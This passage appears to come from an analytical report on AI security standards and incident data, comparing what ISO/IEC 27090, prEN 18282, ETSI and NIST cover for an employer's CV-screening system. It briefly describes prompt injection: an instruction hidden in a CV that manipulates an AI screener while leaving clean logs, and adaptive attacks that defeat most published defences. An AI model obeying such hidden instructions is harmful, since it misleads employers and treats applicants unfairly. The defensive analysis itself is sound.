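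These figures cannot separate conventional causes from AI-specific ones. The misuse category includes both fraudsters who make fake videos with a model that works normally and people who attack a model by injecting prompts. Huwyler also describes the sample inconsistently. One passage gives the period as 2019 to 2025 and names unreliable outputs and bias as the most common failures.

In the CVE records that Maugeri classified, conventional flaws in AI software were about twice as common as attacks on AI itself. These records count flaws rather than incidents. The CVE list also leaves out most flaws in models, so the true ratio is probably lower.

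Any count of known incidents is likely to understate AI-specific attacks. Malware on a laptop can set off an alarm, and investigators know what to look for. When an instruction hidden in a CV manipulates an AI screening tool, the log shows only a valid upload and a high score. Ordinary failures could therefore make up most recorded incidents even if AI-specific attacks were just as frequent.

The claim is plausible but untested. Testing it would require incident reports that record how the attacker got in, which conventional controls failed and whether a model's behaviour contributed. The reports would have to allow more than one cause per incident, because a hijacked AI tool and a stolen credential can both contribute to the same theft. Experts at the workshop held by Gekker and colleagues ranked better sharing of information and incidents as the second most important priority.

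### Which complaints the newer documents answer

Much of the criticism predates the documents an employer would use today. Madhavan and colleagues finished their audit in May 2024, and Pötsch's comparison dates from the same year, both before ETSI adopted its European standard and ISO published ISO/IEC 27090. The 2026 agenda is more recent, but its auditing chapter does not name ETSI's standard among the existing frameworks.

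| Complaint | What the documents of 2025 and 2026 add | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| No measurable thresholds | The draft prEN 18282 has a clause on acceptance criteria | A stated strength of attack and an acceptable success rate |
| Risk assessment without a method | ISO/IEC 27090 describes at least a dozen threats, and prEN 18282 sets out the steps of an assessment | A common way to rate probability and damage |
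| Weak coverage of agents | ETSI limits an AI system's permissions on other systems | NIST's planned volume on agents, and rules for agents that review each other |
| Slow revision | CEN and CENELEC can skip a formal vote | A quick way to add a newly discovered attack |
| Certificates for processes | prEN 18282 requires providers to test their security measures | A certificate tied to a particular version of a model |

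The newer documents address the complaint about method more fully than the other complaints. An employer can now start from the threats in ISO/IEC 27090, but it still has to decide how serious each one is.

The complaint about thresholds is largely unanswered, and more precise wording alone would not resolve it. Attackers who adapt have beaten most published defences against prompt injection, so a strict limit might rule out nearly every language model that reads untrusted text, while a lenient one would give false reassurance. For now, standards bodies could require providers to publish the conditions and results of their attack tests, so that buyers could compare products before anyone agrees on an acceptable rate of successful attacks.

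Certificates will improve only partly once prEN 18282 is in use. The evidence for a recruitment system should then include tests of its security measures, but the employer would have to repeat those tests after each monthly retraining.

The newer documents make the least progress on agents and slow revision. NIST's volume on agents does not yet have an outline. Until it is published, an employer that gives its CV system an email account has to rely on ETSI's rule on permissions and its own judgement.
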